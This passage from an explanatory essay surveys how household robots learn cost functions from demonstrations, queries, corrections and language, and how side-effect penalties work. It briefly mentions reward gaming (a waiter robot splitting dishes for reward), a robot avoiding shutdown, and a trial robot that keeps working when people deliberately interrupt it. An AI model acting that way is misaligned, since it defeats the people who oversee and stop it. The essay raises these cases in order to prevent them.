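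People also can't attend to everything at once. Suppose somebody guides an arm that carries coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. They pass a laptop at 10 cm one time and at 40 cm the next. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or perhaps they were busy with the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem with a version of the exponential rule that, written for costs, is

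P(motion) ∝ exp(−(a₁ × w₁ × φ₁ + a₂ × w₂ × φ₂ + …))

Here φ is the total of a feature, w is its weight, and a is how closely the person attended to it. Only the product of a and w matters. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.1 therefore predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 0.2 with an attention of 1, and no number of such demonstrations can tell them apart. Their remedy is to find the neglected features and ask about them:

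1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who care about a distance and attend to it tend to keep it steady.
2. Compare that variation with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, because a spread of 10 cm may be large for one feature and small for another.
3. Tell the person which feature is unclear, for example the distance to the laptop, and ask for more demonstrations with that in mind.
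4. Fit the weights again. For the feature just named, rely on the new demonstrations, and for the others rely on the old ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real arm carrying a mug. They all knew the four aims: an upright mug, a low path over the table, and a safe distance from both the laptop and anyone nearby. Before giving three more demonstrations for each task, they got one of three kinds of help:

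| Help before the new demonstrations | Change in the quality of the learned cost |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| They watched the robot's current motion | −0.016 |
| The robot named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

On this scale, 1 is the range between the worst and best test motions, so the gain is about 2% of that range. When no feature was named, the extra demonstrations made the learned cost slightly worse. People who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

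Most of the benefit seems to come from step 4. When Merker and colleagues pooled the old demonstrations with the ones people gave after hearing the feature's name, quality fell by 0.017. When they applied step 4 to all three groups, the groups no longer differed significantly. The name matters because it justifies relying on the new demonstrations for that feature and no other. In this study the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't always do in practice. People did not find the work significantly lighter. Five of the 12 preferred hearing the name, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no help.

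This test would miss a feature that never changes. If people carry water across the living room only when nobody is watching television, every route has a disturbance of zero. Disturbance then varies less than any feature people took care to control, so a search for high variation won't flag it. The robot needs to learn about disturbance in some other room, or ask.

### Asking people to choose between two motions

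To learn from a choice, the robot shows two motions, the person picks one, and the program raises the probability of every set of weights that made the pick likely. The robot can also select the question that should teach it most. In the living room, suppose again that w is either 0.5 or 2, with equal chances, and that the sharpness is 0.5. Settling the matter completely would take one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The three possible questions are worth less than that:

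| Question | Chance of picking the quieter route if w = 0.5 | Chance if w = 2 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.66 bits |
| A or C | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| C or B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.26 bits |

The robot should ask about A and B. If the person picks B, the probability that w = 2 rises to 89%, almost as high as after the robot watches them walk along B.

Questions about these routes cannot reveal the noise weight v, because all the routes cross the same two metres of tile. *CRED* avoids this problem by generating new rooms. The program draws several sets of weights from its current probability distribution over them and plans the best motion for each set. It then searches for an arrangement of objects or ground surfaces in which a person's choice between two of these motions would give the most information about the weights. For the noise weight, it might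 generate a living room with carpet along one route.

In the user study in *CRED*, participants answered six questions per task. For an arm that had to avoid carrying a cup over electronics, the rewards learned from *CRED*'s questions had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended ones. Random motions in random rooms gave 0.75, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a method that stayed in one setting gave 0.51. For a delivery robot choosing between surfaces, the corresponding figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found *CRED*'s questions easier to answer. Because the instructions set the correct preference, the study measures how fast the robot learns a known preference and doesn't measure how steady people's own preferences are.

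A robot can also make up for poor demonstrations by asking questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the same diagnosis, that demonstrators neglect some features. The program keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the features people attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks mostly about the neglected features, because it is most uncertain about them. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

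In a study with 12 people, correcting the starting beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned cost, and doing both helped most. Naming the feature also cut the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Merker and colleagues simulated the demonstrations instead of collecting them from the participants, and the program had the correct diagnosis throughout.

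Answering such questions is much less physically demanding than guiding an arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 among people who guided the arm in the earlier study. The overall workload was not significantly lower, however, so thinking about what you want seems to take about as much effort either way.

Naming one feature in the instructions makes it harder to learn how much of that feature a person would trade for another. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, the learned costs improved over the first few questions and then got worse. A person who looks only at the distance to the laptop will pick the motion that stays farther away. Their answers reveal the sign of the weight, but not how much tilting of the cup or closeness to a person they would accept in return. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over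 the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the neglected feature becomes clearer. Later questions should then offer motions that are better on one feature and worse on another, with the person free to weigh both.

### When the cost lacks the feature

All of these methods assume that the right cost is somewhere among the candidates. Suppose the living-room robot sees somebody take a fourth route that passes the cat's basket, takes 35 seconds and causes 8 points of disturbance. Route B is both faster and quieter, so no sensible value of w explains the trip. A robot with a fixed sharpness draws a conclusion all the same:

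| Assumed sharpness | Chance of the trip if w = 0.5 | Chance of the trip if w = 2 | Probability of w = 0.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000012 | 0.0000012 | 91% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

At a sharpness of 0.5, the trip is almost impossible under both candidate values of w, but slightly less so under w = 0.5. The robot therefore assigns a 91% probability to the person caring little about the viewer, even though the person only wanted to see the cat.

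Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate the sharpness together with the weights. A sharpness near zero makes the trip to the cat tens of thousands of times as likely, so the robot settles on that value and leaves its beliefs about w unchanged. The low estimate is also a sign that its cost function is missing something. They call the estimated sharpness the robot's situational confidence. When people guided the arm to avoid a laptop, a feature in the robot's cost function, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every set of weights.

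The same idea works when somebody pushes the robot while it moves. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

confidence = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²))

Here k is the number of directions a person can push in, and λ is how much the model assumes people dislike effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height, and lowering the cup by a certain amount takes a push with a squared size of 4. Somebody who presses almost straight down might use 5, for a difference of 1. Somebody who lowers the cup by accident while turning it upright might use 20, for a difference of 16 and a confidence 16 times lower. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the push was about a feature it knows.

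Another 12 people tested this on an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's cost lacked the feature they had to correct. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the cost included the feature, the two performed about equally well. Estimating confidence keeps the robot from learning something false about the table, but a person still has to add the missing feature before the robot can hold the cup upright.

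### Crediting the wrong feature

A robot that lacks the feature a person cares about can still be highly confident if another feature happens to fit the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues repeated the task of keeping the cup away from people's bodies, but had participants start from a different position. Some of the resulting paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. In a room without a laptop, the cost it learned would give it no reason to keep hot coffee away from people.

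Some participants took a short path past the laptop while avoiding their own bodies, and those demonstrations produced low confidence. Combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation, although that explanation still ranked above the others. Varied demonstrations therefore help, and people can easily provide them by starting from several places or moving the laptop.

Choices between pairs can be ambiguous in the same way. If the quieter route is also the darker one in every pair, the answers fit a dislike of bright light as well as they fit consideration for the viewer. A network can find more of these accidental explanations than a short list of features can. Bobu and colleagues note that a richer set of candidate costs makes a missing feature harder to detect, since some candidate will usually explain the first few inputs fairly well. It takes many inputs to show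 that no single candidate explains them all.

Merker and colleagues also found accidental weights on things irrelevant to the task, such as an apple on the table. In their simulations, pulling those weights towards zero on its own improved the learned cost, but less than the full method did.

### Improving the robot's own motion

Guiding an arm with seven joints through a whole motion is hard, and it is often easier to see what is wrong with a motion the robot proposes. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, built a system that needs only small improvements. The robot samples several motions, ranks them by its current reward function and shows them in a simulator, since an untrained robot might propose something dangerous. The person can then respond in one of three ways:

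- **Re-ranking.** The person looks down the ranked list on a touch screen and taps the first motion that is better than the one at the top. With a carton of eggs, they might pick a lower-ranked motion that keeps the carton upright and close to the table.
- **Moving the arm.** The person takes hold of the arm and shifts one point of the motion, for instance to keep a knife away from a vase of flowers.
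- **Dragging a point on a screen.** This has the same purpose on robots whose arms people can't move freely by hand.

Re-ranking takes the least effort, but the robot learns nothing from it when every motion on the list is bad and the order is already right. Moving a single point helps in that case, and also when a motion is good apart from one small error.

After each response, the program shifts the weights towards the features of the improved motion, much like the update rule of Avaei and colleagues. Jain and colleagues prove that the robot's average regret shrinks at the same rate as it would with perfect demonstrations, even though nobody shows it the best motion. They tested the system on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, and report that people could train the robot in a few minutes with a few responses. Their features describe how the carried object relates to the things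 around it, so the robot can learn to move a heavy object around a fragile one instead of over it.

When a person moves one point of a robot's motion, the robot must infer whether and how the rest should change. Jain and colleagues keep every other point where it was. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) spread the change along the path, arguing that people who correct a smooth motion probably don't want a sudden spike in it.

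Suppose a motion has 11 points, and somebody moves the middle one 20 cm farther from a laptop. If the change fades evenly towards the fixed start and goal, the neighbouring points move by 16, 12, 8 and 4 cm on each side. If every point moves directly away from the laptop, their distances from it grow by 100 cm in total, compared with 20 cm if only the middle point moves. With the same learning rate, the weight on the laptop then changes five times as much. The same correction can therefore produce a strong or a weak preference depending on how the change is spread, which the person never sees. Zhang and Dragan reduced this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each way of spreading the change.

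In their simulations, spreading the change widely worked better in simple scenes but worse in cluttered ones, because the shifted points passed other objects and the program changed the weights on those too. Their user study also favoured spreading, mainly where there was little clutter. A living room full of furniture may need narrow corrections, and a robot could show the person the whole corrected path and ask whether that is what they meant.

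Corrections have diminishing returns. Zhang and Dragan give an upper bound on expected regret that is proportional to 1/√N after N corrections, provided the corrections lower the true cost on average. A household therefore has to make four times as many corrections to halve the bound.

### Spoken instructions as costs

People can use language to tell a robot directly what matters. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) trained a network that takes a sentence and a picture of the scene and produces a map of extra costs and a second map for speed. The planner adds these to its existing cost. Instructions such as "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle" remain in force, but an instruction to go to a certain place applies only until the robot gets there.

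In the simulated scenes, the original planner failed on 6.4% of the tasks. One sentence from a person fixed 81% of those failures, and a second raised that to 93%. The planner had mostly failed by getting stuck on the way to its goal, so these results are good evidence that people can guide a robot around an obstacle with sentences. They are weaker evidence about whether the robot can learn a household's preferences that way.

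An auditor can display the map and see which places have a high cost, which is more than most networks allow, but the map covers only one scene. The instruction to stay away from the bottle also doesn't specify how many seconds of delay are acceptable, so that trade-off comes from the network's training data.

### Costs that language models write and edit

Language models can write the cost as program code instead, which people can at least read. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covered methods in which the model writes a whole reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a more limited method called FLEX, in which a model edits only the list of features and demonstrations still set the weights. Suppose a robot that has a feature for a wooden bowl is carrying coffee, and somebody types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"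 The model goes through three steps:

1. It adds a feature if the list doesn't already cover the complaint, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code that measures it.
2. It broadens features that are too narrow for the likely intention, so that the laptop feature now covers phones and other electronics.
3. It removes features that don't matter for the task, here the bowl.

In simulated navigation tasks that called for all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list and only removed features scored 0.83. Having the model rewrite the whole list at once scored 0.78, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99 across the seven kinds of task. Splitting the edit into steps makes the result more reliable and gives a person three small changes to check instead of one large one.

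Twelve people then typed their own corrections for simulated arms. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both of the limited methods at understanding what they meant. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and all were easy to guess, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. FLEX relies on the model's common sense, which works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. If someone wants the robot to stay away from a particular wooden bowl because it was their grandmother's, the model may remove the bowl from the list.

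FLEX also does not account for how strongly people word their instructions. "Stay even further away from the laptop" directly describes a weight, but the method uses sentences only to decide which features belong in the cost. The person has to show the extra distance in a demonstration, with all the problems that demonstrations have.

### Whether the values become easier to inspect

A household can discuss a list of features in plain words far more easily than 1,300 numbers. They can see that the robot's list includes closeness to electronics but not noise. Each edit also has a sentence attached, so someone who wonders why the robot avoids the calculator can trace that behavior to a remark about a laptop.

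The names can mislead, though. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen used a feature called "distance from end-effector to stove" (the end-effector is the robot's hand). The code measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the hand could pass close to the stove's edge while the measured distance still looked safe. Someone who read only the name would have missed this. As with a hand-written cost, placing the robot near the edge of the stove and checking the feature's value would reveal the problem.

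Designers also write some of the values into the prompt, the written instructions for the language model. In both of their 2026 papers, Merker and colleagues use a model to sort relevant features from irrelevant ones. They instruct it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring it, and to leave the feature out when in doubt. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the program then ignores the rejected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the program asks the model the same question ten times, and the more often the model rejects a feature, the more strongly the program pulls that feature's weight towards zero.

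This works well for apples and forks on a table. In a living room, the same prompt might well exclude the viewer's irritation, since nothing terrible happens when a robot crosses in front of a film. The prompt also handles unusual wishes poorly, because its question is about a typical person rather than the one the robot serves. The prompt is a hand-written specification of values too, and an auditor should read it along with the weights.

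The exchange rates stay as hidden as before unless somebody works them out. After each edit, the software could plan a few familiar routes with the old and new cost functions and show the household what changed: "Because you mentioned the laptop, I now keep away from all electronics. The trip to the table takes 4 seconds longer." The person could then accept the edit, limit it to the laptop, or decide that 4 seconds is too much.

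## Specifying costs for household robots

Someone who asks a robot to bring the laundry basket downstairs wants the basket to move and nearly everything else in the house to stay as it is. A cost function made of distance, time and effort accounts for the trip but not for the state of the rest of the house. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that designers forget such wishes because there are so many of them and we are used to having them satisfied.

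One example is a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves. Later dishes count for less, which encourages it to hurry. The robot might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or keep serving through a power cut. It might also split one dish into several to earn more. If each second of delay reduces the reward by 1%, stopping for ten seconds to wipe its wheels loses it about a tenth of the reward for a dish, and it earns nothing for keeping the furniture clean.

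### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of this problem. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The vase has zero weight in the reward function, so even a tiny gain in speed justifies the damage.

If going around a vase takes a robot 3 seconds longer, any penalty above 3 seconds for breaking it will make the robot go around, and no household would argue about the number. It is harder to think of including the vase at all, along with the electrical socket the robot might short out and the walls it might scrape. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anybody can list every such disruption. They propose looking for a general remedy because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture,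 for example, is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. They also reason that people have arranged their rooms to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make a room worse than better.

### Penalising lost possibilities

Penalizing a robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state would discourage side effects, but it would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot takes the dish off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi.

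Their own penalty has the form

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where β sets how much the penalty counts, and d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline. For d they propose relative reachability, the average loss in what the robot can still bring about:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all possible states s, and |S| is the number of them. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

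A room with a chair that can stand in two places and two vases that can each be intact or broken has eight possible arrangements. Moving the chair carries no penalty, because the robot can move it back. Breaking one vase makes four arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5β. Breaking both makes six unreachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75β. An older measure, which depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

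If avoiding a vase takes a 3-second detour, β must exceed 6 for the robot to take it. But β can't be too large, because some jobs require irreversible changes. If an omelette is worth 50 seconds and requires breaking two eggs, which are counted the same way as vases, the robot will make it only if β is below about 67. With a β of 10, the robot will therefore avoid the vase and still make the omelette.

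However, the formula doesn't account for what each object is worth to the household. Breaking either a jam jar or a grandmother's vase halves the number of reachable arrangements, so at β = 10 the robot would break either one to save more than 5 seconds. In a room full of vases, breaking the second adds only 0.25β to the penalty and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001β, so the penalty deters the robot less as it does more damage. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning those weights from people. That would help, but it brings back the exchange rates that the general penalty was supposed to save the engineer from specifying.

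The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the robot compares the room with what would have happened had it never acted, it no longer interferes with the sushi. But a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. The robot then has to simulate what follows, or it will miss delayed damage, such as the breaking of a vase it has just placed on the belt.

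Relative reachability with this stepwise baseline avoided all these faults in small simulated grids. But for each version of the penalty, the researchers picked the β that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences that was hidden from the robot. A household has no such score to tune against. The exact calculation also covers every pair of states, so it is impractical beyond simple grids. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. A robot halfway through lifting a tray of glasses is in a similar position.

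Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals the robot could still pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with the task:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the task reward, λ is the weight on the penalty, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. Suppose that if the robot does nothing, it could earn 10 under an auxiliary reward that depends on an intact vase and 8 under another that depends on standing by the window. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and doesn't change the second, so the ratio of the change to the original total is 10/18. With λ at its default of 0.67, the penalty is 0.37, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

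The auxiliary rewards can be random. In a test where the robot could wedge a crate into a corner permanently, five random rewards were enough to stop it from doing so, because losing an option tends to hurt many goals at once. The penalty also covers gains in ability, because Turner and colleagues want to discourage the robot from avoiding being switched off, which would leave it with more ability than if it accepted shutdown.

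The value of λ matters a great deal. In their grids, a robot with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing would have ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does its job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. In a home, someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

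Both penalties also discourage changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, because making it affects the water and the coffee maker.

### Reading wishes from the room

A room already contains evidence about what its owner wants. If a vase has stood for months where people walk, somebody has probably been taking care of it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs no demonstration, only the room as the robot finds it:

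P(room | w) = Σ P(past, room | w)

The sum runs over everything the owner, Alice, could have done before the robot arrived, and w contains the weights in her reward. The program searches for the weights that make the present room most likely. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote, using a factor λ to set how much the designer's reward counts.

A simplified calculation shows how the evidence builds up. Assume that a careless person has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over each time they pass, that a careful person has a 1% chance, and that Alice is equally likely to be either. After 30 passes, the vase has a 4% chance of still standing if she is careless and a 74% chance if she is careful, so if it is still standing, the robot can be about 95% sure that she cares. After one pass, the robot can be only 52% sure, barely more than the 50% it started with.

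Shah and colleagues compared the method with three others on small simulated grids:

| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change in the features | Relative reachability | Wishes inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
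| Train that needs a new battery, which the written reward omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot that inferred Alice's preferences concluded from just two apples in a basket that she wanted more picked.

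The last row is the single-pass case. Alice would not have broken that vase even if she didn't care about it, so the robot can't infer from the intact vase whether she cared. The robot failed only when it knew where Alice had started. When it allowed for every possible starting place, some of the walks it imagined went past the vase, and it avoided the vase. In a house, the things nobody goes near may well include the most precious, such as the china on a high shelf.

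Other wrong conclusions are easier to miss. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing, and the robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. By the same reasoning, a robot would infer from a half-empty biscuit tin that the household dislikes biscuits. The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been at work. If it overestimates, it still learns what not to break, but it concludes from only two apples collected in 100 steps that she isn't interested in apples.

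An untidy room is harder, because the inferred reward assigns no value to cleanliness even though someone has asked the robot to clean. Ideally, Shah and Krasheninnikov would have the robot notice the conflict and ask Alice. The method also needs a model of how the house works and a list of features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned components and reproduced skills in simulated bodies from a single state. Those results do not show that the method would work in a kitchen where four people have left things out for different reasons.

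### Which side effects people accept

Some side effects are not worth a detour to avoid. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) asked people about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. Of the 180 people who gave valid answers, about 77% said they would tolerate this, though their average tolerance was moderate, at 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52% said their trust in the robot's abilities would not change, but 34% said it might if the problem continued.

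Severity made a clear difference in a parallel survey about self-driving cars, where 88% of respondents would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. All these answers concern imagined robots, and some respondents might change their minds if their wall actually got wet every day.

Many people would also change their homes to suit the robot. About 74% were willing to put up a protective sheet, and 64% of those, nearly half of everyone asked, would pay $10 for it. In simulations of a robot pushing a box, a person who had seen at most five of the robot's trips could choose a change, such as covering a rug, that removed the side effect. This approach works even when the robot has no concept of a rug, but it moves the work from the engineer to the resident, who may reasonably feel that the robot should adapt to the house.

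In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) limit how much task performance a robot gives up to avoid side effects. The robot learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, but the task has priority, and a number called the slack sets how far the robot may fall short of its best performance on the task. If pushing a box over a rug takes 20 seconds and going round takes 26, the robot goes round only if its slack is at least 6 seconds. They point out that a user might prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long.

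Slack is easier to discuss with a household than β or λ because it is the longest acceptable delay. But a single slack applies the same limit to everything the robot might damage. A household might accept five seconds of delay to protect the rug and five minutes to protect a wedding photograph, so the engineer would need different limits for different things. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public repository of observed side effects, with the setting and date of each, and could give an engineer a better starting list than memory would.

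### Where things belong

A tidying robot has almost the opposite job, because the household wants it to move many things. Distance is a poor guide to where they should go. If a mug on the table is two metres from the bookcase and five metres from its cupboard, a planner that clears the table by minimising distance will put the mug in the bookcase. Adding a penalty equivalent to more than three metres of travel for using the wrong shelf corrects this, but the right shelf differs from house to house.

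In *Organizing Objects by Predicting User Preferences through Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues borrowed a method from film recommendations. They gathered data online from more than 1,200 people and used the choices of people with similar habits to predict which objects a new user would want kept together. In the later *TidyBot* (2023), Wu, Antonova and colleagues used a language model to turn a few examples from one person into general rules, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the wardrobe. The rules gave the right place for 91.2% of new objects in a benchmark, and a real robot put away 85.0% of the objects in its tests.

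At 91.2% accuracy, a robot that tidies 30 things a day still puts two or three of them in the wrong place, and somebody has to look for them. An engineer can weigh that search time against the nuisance of being asked a question. If finding a misplaced object takes five minutes and answering a question takes ten seconds, a robot that is 70% sure where an object goes should ask, because the expected search time is 90 seconds. At 97% the expected search time is 9 seconds, so the robot should go ahead without asking. These numbers change if the person is on the phone, or if the object is a set of keys needed at seven in the morning.

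A robot can also take examples from the room as it finds it, as with the basket of apples, but a mug beside a computer may be somebody's unfinished tea rather than a sign of where mugs belong. People outside the household can give only a rough description of what is wanted. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a simulation benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, crowd workers wrote the starting and goal conditions of each activity in a simple logical language that allows many final arrangements to count as correct. This works for a benchmark, but crowd workers can't know which of four cupboards a particular household uses for its mugs.

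### Which chores people hand over, and whose time counts

The same benchmark began with a survey on what people want robots to do. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and how-to articles and had 1,461 people in the United States rate them on a ten-point scale. Each activity received fifty ratings. Tedious chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

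The ranking fits a wish to avoid unpleasant work better than a wish to save time, since people want to keep playing games themselves even though games can fill an evening. The two motives are hard to separate, though, because handing over the scrubbing also frees time, and the survey measured how much people wanted to delegate each activity but not why. In a follow-up, researchers could ask people to rate each chore for length and unpleasantness, and check which rating predicts the wish to delegate it.

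The time that people hope to save is in any case their own, whereas a planner usually counts the robot's. Compare two ways of washing a floor:

| Plan | Robot's time | People at home | Person-minutes of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now at full speed | 40 min | 2 | 80 |
| Wait until everyone has left, then work slowly | 90 min | 0 | 0 |

If the cost function penalizes all of the robot's time, the planner will choose a faster plan over a slower one that leaves less scrubbing. A household that hates scrubbing but has no deadline would probably prefer the slower plan. The engineer can instead assign a cost to the minutes when somebody is waiting, hears the noise or has to supervise, and almost none to the robot's other minutes. When someone is waiting for dinner, the original penalty on time is still about right.

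### Time in policies without a planner

Many newer household robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, instead of a costmap and a classical planner. If the model learns only by imitation, nobody writes a cost function for it. But its makers need a reward if they want it to improve through practice, and that reward again includes time.

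In Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, from the company Physical Intelligence, the reward for each step is:

- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded
- minus a large constant, C, at the last step, if it failed
- −1 at every other step

The total reward for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took. The researchers chose this reward because it fits essentially any task.

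A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the system uses its predictions to score each stretch of movement. Suppose the prediction falls from 300 steps to 230 over a stretch of 50 steps. The drop of 70 exceeds the 50 steps taken by 20, so the stretch scores +20. If the robot had slowed down to pass a glass and the prediction had fallen only to 260, the stretch would have scored −10. The robot's model trains on stretches both above and below a threshold score, each labeled accordingly, and runs with the above-threshold label during operation. Slowing down near the glass therefore lowers the score unless it makes failure less likely.

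The constant C sets how many time steps a failure counts for. If a quick method takes 100 steps and sometimes fails, while a careful one takes 200 and never fails, the quick one earns more reward on average if its chance of failure is below 100/C. That threshold is 10% when C is 1,000 and 1% when C is 10,000. This assumes a robot that follows the reward perfectly, but training keeps the model fairly close to recorded behaviour, so the robot should keep some of the demonstrators' care.

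People can also bring in other values through their corrections, because the training treats every movement by an expert who takes over as good, however long it takes. People decide what counts as success, too. For an espresso, the robot had to finish within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as spilling the coffee. One shirt-folding test required the collar to face up. A household version could count an attempt as failed if the robot scratched the table, though somebody would have to notice the scratch. An auditor should ask to see the instructions given to the people who label attempts as successful.

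Amin and colleagues also measure speed, reporting throughput, the number of successes per hour, alongside the success rate. Their method more than doubled throughput on varied laundry and on espresso, and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. Throughput alone would be a risky measure for a home because it doesn't count failures. A robot that attempts 20 jobs an hour and succeeds at 18 scores higher than one that succeeds at all 12 it attempts, even though the faster robot ruins two jobs an hour. Failures can do more harm in a home, where a job may involve somebody's favourite cup, than in a factory, where a badly folded box can be thrown away.

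### What the home trials of 2026 report

Physical Intelligence reports that its robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is useful evidence that the robot is reliable at one chore, but it doesn't show how loud the robot was or whether anyone could have left the room.

Larger trials were due in 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), the Wuhan company Hubei Giga World Robot planned to lend 100 humanoid robots to ordinary households from the third quarter of the year. In a promotional video, its robot makes the bed, cooks eggs, cleans the toilet and feeds the fish. More than 2,000 people wrote to the company to express interest. One wanted more time with her children. Another, who had two dogs and two cats, asked whether a robot would really help with the mess.

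The article appeared before the trial and gives no figures for speed, noise, breakages or how often a person has to step in. It reports that the robot keeps working until its tasks are finished, even when somebody deliberately disrupts it. The company presents this persistence as a strength, and it probably is when the obstacle is a toy left on the floor. But someone who steps in front of the robot because the baby has just fallen asleep would want it to stop, and a reward for finishing the job gives it no incentive to do so.

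Other makers have started with smaller robots that do less. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes the Qiyuan Q1, which is 88 cm tall, weighs 15 kg, and is meant for companionship and entertainment. Its small size may reduce the risk to children and older people. A light robot's safety depends less on its cost function, because badly chosen cost weights do less harm in a 15 kg robot than in a 60 kg one. On housework, Robohub wrote in October 2026 that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, and that even folding remained a challenge.

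A trial in 100 homes could answer several questions that designers now settle by guesswork. For each chore, it could record the minutes residents spent waiting or supervising, the noise where they sat, everything broken or misplaced, and each time an employee took control remotely. If the 100 robots broke nothing in 30 days, the true rate could still be about one breakage per home every thousand days, or roughly every three years. Households could then say whether that rate is acceptable and how much slower they would let the robot work to reduce it.

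## Specifying costs for care robots

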